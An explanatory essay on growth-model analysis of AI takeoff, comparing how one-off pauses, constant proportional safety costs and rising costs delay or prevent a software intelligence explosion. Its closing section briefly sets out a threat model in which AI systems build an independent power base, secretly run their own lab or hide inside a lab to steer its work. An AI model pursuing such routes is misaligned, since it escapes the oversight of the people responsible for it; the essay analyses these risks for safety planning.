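# Fixed delays and proportional safety costs in models of AI takeoff

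## How does AI research speed itself up, and in what ways can safety work slow it?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching people at intellectual work to far exceeding them. Its speed depends largely on research feedback, the loop in which better AI does more or better AI research, which produces better AI. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

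Good's conclusion does not follow from the loop alone. Many technologies help to improve themselves (better computer chips run better chip-design software) without runaway progress, because each improvement also uses up some of the easy discoveries. Economists and AI researchers have used equations from the theory of economic growth to work out which effect is stronger. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) judged from a rough calculation that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be strengthening.

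Safety work can slow AI research because it takes time, people and computing power that could otherwise go into the next improvement. A developer might halt for several months, give a tenth of its chips to monitoring, or test every new model before using it. Comparing the effects of these measures requires an equation for how AI research speeds itself up.

### The law of motion for ideas

Most takeoff models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in the 1990s. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, wanted to repair a family of growth theories that predicted faster growth wherever the research workforce was larger, a prediction at odds with the record of the industrialised countries. His version allows for ideas getting harder to find:

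dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas. In models of AI it usually means software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. When A doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI workers. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. R is research effort at a given moment, which can be thought of as the number of researchers at work, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

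The exponent λ measures how much adding parallel research effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, an effect economists call "stepping on toes", so λ is normally below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the team multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.5.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of A, the form that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses:

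growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If the team stays the same size while A doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. With β = 1, a team that used to improve software by 10% a year would then improve it by 5% a year.

Suppose that research effort grows by 10% a year and that A grows at a steady rate. For that rate to stay steady, R^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so A must grow at λ/β times 10%. This ratio is the returns to research, r = λ/β. It is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort counts all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain that they use cumulative effort because a field that doubled its workforce overnight would not double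 its technology by the next morning.

Nothing so far is a feedback loop of the kind Good had in mind. Human researchers do not multiply when software improves, but AI researchers do. Suppose that AI does all of the research and that the stock of chips, C, stays fixed. Research effort is then the number of chips times the work each chip can do, R = C × A. Putting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

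and, after dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is constant. Raising A now speeds growth by adding researchers (the λ in the exponent) and slows it by using up easy ideas (the −β). As software improves, growth gets faster if λ is larger than β and slower if λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

Holding chips fixed is a deliberate simplification. A faster chip needs a new factory process, while better software can spread through an existing data centre at once, so the feedback loop could run fastest through software. If the loop accelerates with no growth in chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

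### Three growth regimes

Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Since 2^(β−λ) equals 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), doubling times stay constant when r = 1, lengthen when r is below 1 and shorten when r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate how AI research can speed itself up with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two such researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the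 second takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

They also give cases in realistic units, where the first doubling after full automation takes about a month. The table shows two of these and the borderline case between them, with λ = 1.

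| Returns to research | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings (days) | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | Slows down for good |
| r = 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady exponential growth |
| r = 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Speeds up; infinite after about 81 days |

Even the fizzle in the top row improves the software about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson put in roughly the same range as a year of AI progress in 2025 from all sources, including chips. Progress slows when r is below 1, but it can still be fast.

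Doubling times also depend on λ, which sets how strongly they respond to r. If r is still 3 but λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, rather than the earlier 63%. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat research as a mixture of thinking and running experiments. With chips fixed, only the thinking grows as software improves. This lowers the effective λ to 0.3 under their median assumptions, so each doubling at r = 3 takes 87% as long as the last. They apply the same correction to r. Published estimates of r for AI software lie on both sides of 1.

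Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 1/3, λ/β is 3 while Ord's r is about 1.67. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. Ord's exponent is what Cunningham and colleagues call the total elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. From here on, r means λ/β.

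A is a weak point in the model because better software can mean either more copies of the same AI or a cleverer AI, and a single number has to cover both. By Eth and Davidson's convention, a gain in ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice as many copies would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that if quantity can always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT papers, which is hard to believe. The convention can still be used to track modest changes in ability, but over many doublings the exchange rate between copies and cleverness becomes guesswork, and so does any value of r that depends on it. Epoch AI also cautions that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if software progress needs large experiments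 that do not themselves get cheaper.

### What a singularity in the model means

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the equation, A therefore becomes infinite after a time of 1/((λ−β) × g), where g is the initial growth rate. Mathematicians call this point a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects the infinity in the model to happen. He compares it with singularities in physics, where a model must break down because something it left out has become dominant. Here the missing factor may be a limit on how good software can get, or the minimum time a feedback loop takes to go around. The model can still be a good description of the years, or months, before that point. Human population growth is a rough precedent. Davidson and colleagues list the population's doublings since the year 0: the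 first took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40. Extending that series in 1960 would have predicted an infinite population before long, but growth began to slow within the decade.

Davidson and Houlden build the breakdown into their simulations by setting a ceiling on software and lowering r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows once r falls below 1, which gives an S-shaped curve. An "explosion" in this literature is therefore the steep part of such a curve. The singularity date is still a useful measure of how close the steep part is, and it makes safety costs easy to compare by how far each one moves it.

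### Four ways to slow the loop

Davidson and Houlden say their scenario has no pauses for people to understand new developments, make sure AI is safe or assess legal risk. The standard model leaves out the slowdown this work would cause, so it has to be added, and it can enter the equation in different places.

A one-off delay halts development once, for a fixed time. For example, an AI developer might stop for six months on reaching an agreed level of capability. In the model, A stays constant during the halt, then resumes growing from the same level under the same law.

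A constant proportional cost always takes the same fraction of research effort or research productivity, as when one worker in ten checks the work of the other nine, however large the staff. If a fraction s of effort is lost, R becomes (1−s) × C × A and progress runs at (1−s)^λ times its former speed. If a fraction s of productivity is lost, δ shrinks to (1−s) × δ. Losing effort slows progress slightly less than losing the same fraction of productivity. With λ = 0.6, a 10% cut in effort slows progress by only about 6%, because the remaining researchers get in each other's way less.

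With a rising cost, the fraction grows as AI becomes more capable, so s in the equation is a function of A instead of a constant. Similarly, each extra storey in a tall building needs more lift shafts, so the lifts take up a growing share of each floor. Monitoring would be a rising cost if more capable systems were disproportionately harder to watch. Some rules would also be rising costs. Ord mentions speed limits on the monthly increase in capability as one possible restriction, and when r is above 1, keeping to such a limit means giving up an increasing share of the progress that would otherwise occur.

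A per-cycle check is a fixed wait repeated with every new generation of AI. A pilot's pre-flight inspection takes about as long for a one-hour flight as for a ten-hour one, so a pilot who makes shorter flights spends more of the day on inspections. Jones's law has no generations because A rises smoothly, so modeling the check requires a version with steps. Ord's work on generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, provides one.

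It is not always clear whether a safety measure is a one-time or a recurring cost. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, considered what would happen if AI systems did the work of aligning their successors, that is, making them behave as people intend. Each generation might need its own fixed amount of this work, which would make it a recurring cost, or one large research effort might find a method that works for every later generation, which would make it a one-time cost. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen. Leike also warned that if each new generation lost much more performance to alignment than the one before, the losses would compound. This rising cost might look constant for a while.

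### The safety tax

Together, such costs are usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax, meaning the extra cost of building AI safely compared with building it without safeguards. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* attributes the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the term's popularity to Paul Christiano. Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) treated reducing this tax as a central aim of alignment research. Besides money, the tax can include developers' time, extra computing power or a less useful product.

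Tax rates in this literature have to be converted to shares of the total before they fit the model. Leike gives the example of a system that has to write every answer twice and keep the better one. He calls this a 100% tax because it uses 100% more computing power for the same result. The same chips then do half as much useful work. A tax of τ, measured relative to the resources the untaxed work needs, takes a share s = τ/(1+τ) of the total. A 10% tax takes about 9%, and a 1,000% tax takes about 91%.

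A single rate is still a poor description of a problem that changes as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) plots the required tax as a function of capability, starting with two extremes. Once-and-done problems have a solution that, once found, takes few resources to apply, as with fire-resistant materials for buildings. Ongoing problems, such as computer security, change as the technology advances and need continuing investment. Most real cases are a mixture, and even error-correcting codes, the paper's example of a clean solution, make each message slightly less efficient to send.

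The graph plots the required safety tax against capability. Capability is total spending so far on making the technology more powerful, and safety is total spending on making it safe, both in dollars or researcher-months. The required tax at each level of capability is the safety spending needed to keep risk acceptable, divided by capability spending. A constant tax gives a horizontal line. For a problem that only has to be solved once, the curve falls back towards zero, because the safety spending stays fixed while capability spending grows. The curve rises if the problem gets harder faster than capability spending grows.

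Cotton-Barratt expects the typical safety tax curve to start low because weak technology needs few precautions, peak while much of the safety research is still undone, and settle at a lower level once that research is complete. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the curve ends up. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, the tax would be highest during the takeoff itself, when AI research is speeding itself up quickly and a developer would have the least time to adjust.

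His functions do not map exactly onto the four costs. A problem that has to be solved only once causes a one-off delay only if capability research has to wait for the solution. If safety and capability research can run in parallel, solving it costs money but causes no delay. The per-cycle check fits worst, because it can take a month yet cost very little money, and he lists the role of serial time among the things his model leaves out.

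The two costs are hard to compare because a halt is measured in months and a proportional cost in per cent. Comparing a six-month halt with a permanent 10% cost requires knowing how many months the 10% cost delays AI in reaching a given level, which depends on r, on λ and on how far away the level is. One might guess that strong feedback makes the proportional cost worse, since progress lost today also slows the progress that would have built on it, while a halt ends. It remains to determine whether this guess is right, and for which values of r.

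## What do a one-off delay and a constant proportional cost each do to the path?

In the standard model with a fixed stock of chips, a one-off delay makes AI reach every later capability level late by the length of the delay. A constant proportional cost slows progress by a constant factor, so AI reaches each level late in proportion to how long it would otherwise have taken. If progress runs at four-fifths of its normal speed, for example, a level that would have taken four years to reach takes five. Neither changes the levels AI passes through or their order.

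### A shift and a stretch

In the standard model with fixed chips, the speed of progress depends only on the current level of software. Write f(A) for that speed, so that dA/dt = f(A). With Jones's law, f(A) is a constant times A^(1+λ−β). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the general form to work out how long software takes to reach a given level. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short piece of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. Adding up all the gains between the starting level and the target gives the length of the road in time:

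T = ∫ dA / f(A)

Suppose the developer halts for a time D before reaching the target. The halt does not change f(A) at any level of A, so every gain takes as long as before and the developer reaches the target at T + D. At any date t after the halt, the software level is A(t − D), so the rest of the path shifts right by D.

A constant proportional cost leaves a fraction s of the original research speed. (Earlier, s was the fraction lost; from here on, that fraction is x.) Progress runs at s × f(A) at every software level, so every gain takes 1/s times as long and the target arrives at T/s. At date t, software is at the level it would have reached at s × t without the cost, so the new path is A(s × t). If s is 0.8, a milestone due after 10 months arrives after 12.5.

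A cut of x in research productivity gives s = 1 − x, and the same cut in research effort gives s = (1 − x)^λ. A tax of τ on productivity gives s = 1/(1+τ), which adds τ × T to a path of length T, making it T × (1+τ). For example, a 25% tax, which is the same as a 20% cut in productivity, makes the path a quarter longer.

A halt and a constant cost both leave the exponent 1+λ−β unchanged. The cost multiplies the speed by the same number at every level, so every doubling takes longer by the same factor and the ratio of each doubling time to the last stays the same. Ord notes that small multiplicative constants usually leave the type of growth unchanged. A constant cost leaves it unchanged at any size below 100% of the speed, because dividing a finite time by s, the fraction of speed that remains, gives another finite time. A 1,000% tax on productivity, which divides the speed by eleven, would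 make the singularity only eleven times as far away.

The proof does not need Jones's law, since f can be any positive function of A. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the loop can change, so their models allow spurts of acceleration that later die down. Davidson and Houlden let r fall as software approaches its ceiling. A halt still shifts these curves, and a constant cost still stretches them. But the proof does need the speed to depend only on A, which fails if the stock of chips grows over calendar time.

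The shift and the stretch already include the effects of compounding. A constant cost slows progress, which leaves fewer researchers to make further progress, but the software level A(s × t) already reflects this, so there is no further loss to add. A halt has the same knock-on effect, since the progress missed during three idle months would also have sped up the months that followed, and the shift already includes that loss.

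### How software levels respond in each regime

The difference between a shift and a stretch depends on the growth regime. When r is below 1, the solution to Jones's law with fixed chips is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + (β−λ) × g × t)^(1/(β−λ))

where A₀ is the starting level and g is the initial growth rate. After a long time, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters, and software grows like a power of t.

Putting t − D in place of t makes less and less difference as t grows, so the ratio between the delayed path and the original one climbs back towards 1. Putting s × t in place of t multiplies software by s^(1/(β−λ)) in the long run, and that factor never fades. If the cost is a cut of x in research effort, then s = (1 − x)^λ, and the long-run factor becomes

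(1 − x)^(r/(1−r))

For a 20% cut at r = 0.8, the exponent is 4, so the factor is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. The developer ends up with about 41% of the software efficiency it would otherwise have had on the same date.

This loss is much larger than the original cut because of research feedback. If the researchers were people, a 20% smaller team would multiply long-run software efficiency by 0.8^r, which is 0.84 here. When the researchers are AI systems, software that is 16% less efficient also means 16% fewer of them, which lowers efficiency again. Successive rounds multiply efficiency by 0.8 raised to the powers r, r², r³ and so on, and these exponents add up to r/(1−r).

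Software still stops falling behind once it is at 41% of the level it would have reached without the cut, because ideas get harder to find. The cut slows progress by 8.5% at any given level of software. But a developer with less software has used up fewer of the easy ideas, and at 41% this makes its research about 9% faster. The two effects then cancel, and from then on software grows at the same percentage rate on any given date as it would have without the cut.

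Software approaches its long-run level, relative to its original path, slowly. With β = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and a first doubling of one month, a three-month pause at the start leaves software at just under 60% of its original path after 42 months, and a permanent 20% cut in effort leaves it at 52%. After ten years, software has recovered to 80% with the pause but fallen to 45% with the cut. With the same parameters, a 20% cut in productivity would reduce software much more, eventually to only 11% of its original path, because it lowers s to 0.8 rather than 0.91.

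At r = 1, software grows at a constant rate. If it doubles every month, a three-month pause leaves it three doublings behind, permanently at an eighth of its original path. A constant 20% cut in productivity lengthens the doubling time from a month to 1.25 months. Software falls to an eighth of its original path after 15 months and to a sixty-fourth after 30, and the gap keeps widening.

When r is above 1, the original path has a singularity at a date t*. A pause of length D moves that date to t* + D, and a constant cost that multiplies productivity by s moves it to t*/s. With β = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, r is 1.6 and the singularity comes after 5.3 months. A three-month pause moves it to 8.3 months, and a 20% cut in productivity moves it to 6.7 months.

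Comparing software levels on the same date becomes misleading in this regime, since just before a singularity a small difference in time makes a huge difference in level. On the day in the sixth month when an unhindered developer has improved its software a millionfold, a developer with the 20% safety cost has improved it 175-fold, and one that paused for three months at the start has improved it only sixfold. Yet the developer with the 20% cost reaches a millionfold improvement about 1.3 months later. The gap in levels matters to someone worried about a rival that does not slow down, but the delay in months is the better measure for the question of how long AI takes to reach a given capability.

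### Level effects and growth effects

Economists have studied the similar question of whether government policy can change long-run growth. A policy has a level effect if it permanently raises or lowers output or technology by some factor, and a growth effect if it permanently changes the growth rate. A research subsidy works like a proportional safety cost in reverse, because it raises research effort by a constant fraction.

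The effect of each depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) examines the growth theories, beginning with Paul Romer's, that Jones's law of motion was meant to repair. In these theories, β is zero and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers, so a lasting subsidy for research raises growth permanently and a lasting tax lowers it permanently.

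Jones tested this against US data. The number of scientists and engineers doing research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, but productivity growth showed no clear upward trend. With β above zero, a subsidy raises growth only for a while, "producing level effects but not growth effects". In his paper on the law of motion, he concluded that long-run growth then depends only on quantities that economists usually treat as fixed, such as the population growth rate.

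When AI does the research, the dividing line between the two cases moves from β = 0 to r = 1. At r = 1 the model becomes dA/dt = k × A, with k constant. This has the same form as Romer's equation with a fixed research staff, so a constant proportional safety cost has a growth effect. When r is below 1, the cost has a level effect, as a research subsidy does in Jones's model. A pause has a level effect at r = 1, but when r is below 1 it has no lasting effect on the ratio of the paths with and without the pause. These terms don't apply when r is above 1, because there is no long-run growth rate for a policy to change.

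These categories describe the path over an infinite future, and they can exaggerate small differences over the next few years. Jones points out in *Growth and Ideas* (2004) that the evidence cannot rule out parameter values just below the one that gives growth effects, and that the economics on either side of the line cannot differ much. The same is true of r. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling of one month, twenty doublings take 23.7 months at r = 0.95, 20 months at r = 1 and 17 months at r = 1.05. A 20% cut in productivity adds 5.9, 5 and 4.3 months respectively, although the three cases are classed as a level effect, a growth effect and a postponed singularity. At r = 0.95, the long-run level after a 20% cut in effort would be 0.8^19, or about 1.4% of the original path, which would look much like a growth effect over any period people are likely to observe.

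### Twenty doublings with a cut or a pause

The table compares a permanent 20% cut in research productivity with a three-month pause over twenty doublings of software efficiency. Twenty doublings is about six orders of magnitude, the low end of the 6 to 16 that Davidson and Houlden consider possible between full automation of AI research and the limits of software. The first doubling takes one month and β is 0.5 throughout, so λ is half of r.

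At r = 1.6, each doubling takes 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, times as long as the last, so the twenty doublings take (1 − 2^(−6)) / (1 − 2^(−0.3)) = 5.2 months. The cut leaves s = 0.8, which increases the total time by a quarter, however long it is.

| Returns to research | Twenty doublings with no safety cost (months) | Added by a 20% cut in productivity (months) | Added by a 3-month pause (months) | Share of the cut's added time in the first ten doublings |
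|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 41.8 | 10.4 | 3 | 33% |
| r = 1 | 20 | 5.0 | 3 | 50% |
| r = 1.2 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 3 | 67% |
| r = 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |

At r = 0.8, the cut delays the millionfold improvement more than three times as long as the pause does. At r = 1.2, the two delays are nearly equal, and at r = 1.6, the cut's delay is less than half as long as the pause's.

A developer that gives up a fifth of its research effort, for example by moving a fifth of its AI workers to monitoring, loses less time. The same twenty doublings take 3.9 months longer at r = 0.8, 2.4 at r = 1, 1.6 at r = 1.2 and 1.0 at r = 1.6. This delay is longer than the three-month pause only at r = 0.8.

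### The break-even rule

A pause and a constant cost delay a milestone equally when T + D = T/s. Solving for D gives the length of the pause that costs as much time as the constant cost:

D = T × (1/s − 1)

The right-hand side is also the delay that the constant cost causes. For a tax of τ on productivity, it reduces to D = τ × T. A permanent 10% cut in productivity means s = 0.9, so 1/s − 1 is one ninth. The cut therefore causes the same delay as a six-month halt if the path would otherwise take 54 months, and less delay if the path is shorter.

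In the standard model, stronger feedback shortens the time needed to reach a given improvement in AI. A constant proportional cost lengthens that time by a fixed proportion, so the stronger the feedback, the less calendar time the cost adds relative to a one-off pause. At r = 1.6, a permanent 10% cut in productivity delays the millionfold improvement by about 17 days.

One small exception can occur over a few doublings when r rises because λ does. A higher λ means researchers get in each other's way less, so each lost researcher matters more, and this can outweigh the benefit of faster doublings. Over the first five doublings, a 20% cut in effort adds 0.54 months at r = 0.8 but 0.67 months at r = 1.6. The exception disappears when there are more doublings, and it does not arise if r rises because ideas get harder to find more slowly (a lower β).

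The comparison also depends on how far away the milestone is. When r is 1 or less, the time needed to reach the milestone grows without limit as it gets further away, so a constant proportional cost eventually causes more delay than any fixed pause. Under the table's assumptions, the delay from the 20% cut in productivity begins to exceed the three-month pause after nine doublings at r = 0.8 and after twelve at r = 1.

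When r is above 1, the time to the singularity is finite, which limits how much delay the cut can add. At r = 1.2 the limit is 3.7 months, and the cut adds more delay than the pause only from the 24th doubling. At r = 1.6 the limit is 1.3 months, so the cut never adds as much delay as the pause. Under the table's assumptions, the same is true for any r above about 1.25.

The far end of Davidson and Houlden's range is sixteen orders of magnitude away, or about 53 doublings. If r stayed at 0.8 all the way, the path would take 45 years and the 20% cut would add another 11. If r stayed at 1.6, the cut would add the same 1.3 months as before. In their simulations, r falls along the way, which lengthens the last part of the path in either case.

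Like distance, the starting speed changes T. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency now doubles every three months and that full automation would speed this up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about 11 days rather than a month. Every path in the table would then take three-eighths as long, and the 20% cut would add only 1.9 months at r = 1. A three-month pause would still add three months, so the cut would cause less delay than the pause even without any acceleration.

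Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a slower example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They assume a first doubling of 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in training efficiency, and take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from an average of historical estimates. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast. By the break-even rule, a 20% cut in productivity would delay this point by a little over four months, as would a pause of the same length.

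Their value of λ is unusual because it is above 1, which means that extra researchers make each other more productive, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Losing a fifth of the research effort would then slow progress by 27% and cause a delay of about six months. With λ this high, a cut in effort slows progress more than an equal cut in productivity, when it would usually slow it less.

### Where the added time falls

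A constant cost adds time to each doubling in proportion to how long that doubling would have taken anyway. When r is above 1, the early doublings take longest, so most of the added time comes early. At r = 1.6, 89% of it falls in the first ten of the twenty doublings. The first doubling alone gains 7.5 days, while the last ten together gain less than five. By the twentieth, software is doubling in about 14 hours, and the 20% cut stretches this to a little over 17. (Waiting times that the model leaves out would probably matter long before then.)

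This is a serious drawback if the purpose of slowing down is safety, because the developer gains almost no time when its AI systems are most capable. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, makes this criticism of slowdowns that restrict AI research to a constant percentage of computing power. Most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability, which the group calls "the opposite of what we want". In its view, speed is most dangerous late in an intelligence explosion, and extra time is also worth more then because more capable AI systems can help with alignment research and governance.

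The criticism depends on r being above 1. At r = 0.8 the later doublings take longest, so two-thirds of the added time falls in the last ten doublings, with 28 days added to the twentieth alone. At r = 1 the added time is spread evenly across the doublings. If r starts above 1 and falls as software nears its ceiling, some of the added time shifts back to the later doublings. But the AI Futures Project worries most about a takeoff in which r stays well above 1 for many doublings, and in that case a constant cost adds the least time at the end.

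Time at lower capability can still be useful. The AI Futures Project notes that if developers cannot stop others from stealing their models, or from training rival models on their outputs, it may be better to spend longer at a stage where there is less to steal. Developers could also use the early time to improve security or do safety research that does not need very capable AI. How much a constant cost helps with safety therefore depends on when the dangerous period comes as well as on how many months the cost adds.

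A pause can add all of its time at one chosen level of capability. A three-month pause after the tenth doubling gives a developer three months with AI systems about a thousand times as efficient as those at the start. To add three months to the last ten doublings with a constant proportional cost at r = 1.6, the developer would have to give up 84% of its research productivity from the tenth doubling onwards. Imposing the same cost from the beginning would add another 24 months to the first ten doublings.

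However, a real pause is unlikely to delay the path without changing its shape. The AI Futures Project expects that if a government made companies stop training new models, they might build up a stock of training data to use afterwards, and human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. It also warns that a long international halt could leave a lot of computing power unused, which might make progress very fast once the agreement ended.

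In the model, progress that continues during a halt shortens the effective delay by the time that progress would otherwise have taken. Suppose r is 1.6 and work during a three-month halt is worth one doubling when development resumes. If the halt comes at the start, that doubling would have taken a month, so the effective delay is two months. If it comes after the tenth doubling, the next doubling would have taken less than four days, so the effective delay is still nearly three months.

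## Which safety costs can prevent an explosion altogether?

In the standard model, a one-off delay or a constant proportional cost postpones the singularity but does not prevent it. The same is true of many costs that vary with capability, including some that rise steeply. Two kinds of cost can prevent the explosion: one that takes up almost all research effort as AI improves, and a requirement that people keep doing some essential part of the research.

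### Why a bounded cost only postpones the singularity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord carries the sum of dA/f(A), the time software takes to reach a given level, on to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, software reaches every level before the date t*, so t* is a singularity. If the total grows without limit, there is no singularity. A singularity also requires the speed f(A) to stay above zero at every level, because growth would stop at the first level where it reached zero. Under Jones's law, the total is finite exactly when r is above 1.

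Suppose that safety work takes a share of research speed that varies with A but always leaves at least a fraction s. Each small gain in A then takes at most 1/s times as long as it would without safety work, so the singularity arrives within a finite time, at most t*/s. This holds even if the safety cost fluctuates or keeps rising towards its upper limit. In the earlier example with r = 1.6, the singularity comes after 5.3 months without safety work. A safety cost that starts at 5% of research speed and rises towards 90%, without ever exceeding it, cannot postpone the singularity beyond 53 months.

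A safety cost that rises toward 100% may still fail to prevent an explosion if it rises too slowly. For example, safety work might leave half of the normal speed during the second doubling, a third during the third, a hundredth during the hundredth, and so on. At r = 1.6, each doubling would take 81% as long as the one before if there were no safety cost, and this effect eventually outweighs the growing cost. The singularity still occurs, but after about 28 months instead of 5.3.

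Removing the singularity also does not guarantee slow progress. Ord points out that if the level of software, A, grew at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it would outgrow every exponential curve without ever becoming infinite. He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of its growth curve, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

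### Costs that rise with capability

Suppose that the share of research effort left for improving AI falls as A^(−w), where w measures how quickly safety work crowds out the rest. At w = 0.1, each doubling of software efficiency reduces the usable share by about 7%. Effective research effort is then C × A × A^(−w), or C × A^(1−w), and Jones's law becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ(1−w)−β)

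Progress accelerates only if λ(1−w) > β, or equivalently r(1−w) > 1. The rising cost therefore lowers the effective return from r to r(1−w), and the explosion ends once w reaches 1 − 1/r.

At r = 1.2 this threshold is 1/6. At the threshold, the share of effort that goes into improving AI falls by about 11% with each doubling. After twenty doublings it is about 10%, equivalent to a safety tax of about 900%. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and assumes that the first doubling takes one month when there is no safety cost.

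| w | Effective return r(1−w) | Effort still usable after 20 doublings | First ten doublings (months) | Next ten doublings (months) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 3.7 | After 15 months |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 25% | 9.0 | 6.9 | After 37 months |
| 1/6 | 1 | 10% | 10.4 | 10.4 | Never |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 3% | 12.4 | 17.5 | Never |

The threshold makes less difference over twenty doublings than the last column suggests. Raising w from 0.1 to 1/6 replaces a postponed singularity with steady exponential growth, but it adds less than five months to the time software takes to improve a millionfold.

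A rising cost also adds more of its delay later than a constant cost does. At r = 1.2, a constant cost adds two-thirds of its delay in the first ten of twenty doublings, while a rising cost with w = 1/6 adds about 70% of its delay in the last ten. The AI Futures Project's objection that constant costs slow AI mostly while it is still fairly weak therefore does not apply to this rising cost.

With stronger feedback, safety work must divert nearly all research effort to prevent an explosion. At r = 1.6 the threshold for w is 3/8, which leaves about 0.5% of effort usable after twenty doublings. At r = 3 the threshold is 2/3 and the usable share is about 0.01%. These figures assume that safety work takes research effort. If it lowers research productivity instead, duplication no longer softens the loss, and the threshold for w falls to λ − β. In the table's case that is 0.1, which leaves 25%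 of productivity after twenty doublings.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar dividing line using a model with a delay before each improvement leads to better research. He defines a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, for how many further gains of the same size each gain in AI research ability produces. If it is above one, progress amplifies itself. The number rises with the strength of the feedback and with the fraction of each gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and it falls as research gets harder. Under Jones's law it equals r(1−w), where 1−w is the surviving fraction. In his basic model, more chips, money or researchers speed up progress without changing this number, and a constant safety cost slows progress without changing it.

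A safety cost that ends the explosion inside one company may not end it across the industry. Burtsev shows that several developers can amplify each other's progress even if none could do so alone, because improvements spread between them through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose that each gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.8 times as large at the same company and another 0.3 times as large at the other. The further gain within each company is smaller than the original, but the total across both is 1.1 times as large. A safety cost would have to bring that total below 1, either by slowing both companies or by reducing the flow of improvements between them.

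### Would the required safety spending keep rising?

For r(1−w) to stay below 1, safety work must take an ever larger share of effort for as long as the explosion would otherwise continue. But in the main argument about how the required share changes, *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) forecasts that the safety tax will peak at mild to moderate superintelligence and then fall.

He expects a low tax at first because systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent base of power. They would need enormous computing power and secrecy to run a leading AI laboratory of their own. Hiding inside an existing laboratory and steering its work would be difficult if the laboratory were watching for it.

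The peak comes from uneven automation. While AI is only about as good as people, no field of research can get far ahead of the others. Somewhat later, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research but not others, and he thinks it is likely to reach that level in capabilities research first because the results are easier to score. Good safety research may also require judgement about questions that nobody can yet test. Required safety spending would then be high when AI helps least with it.

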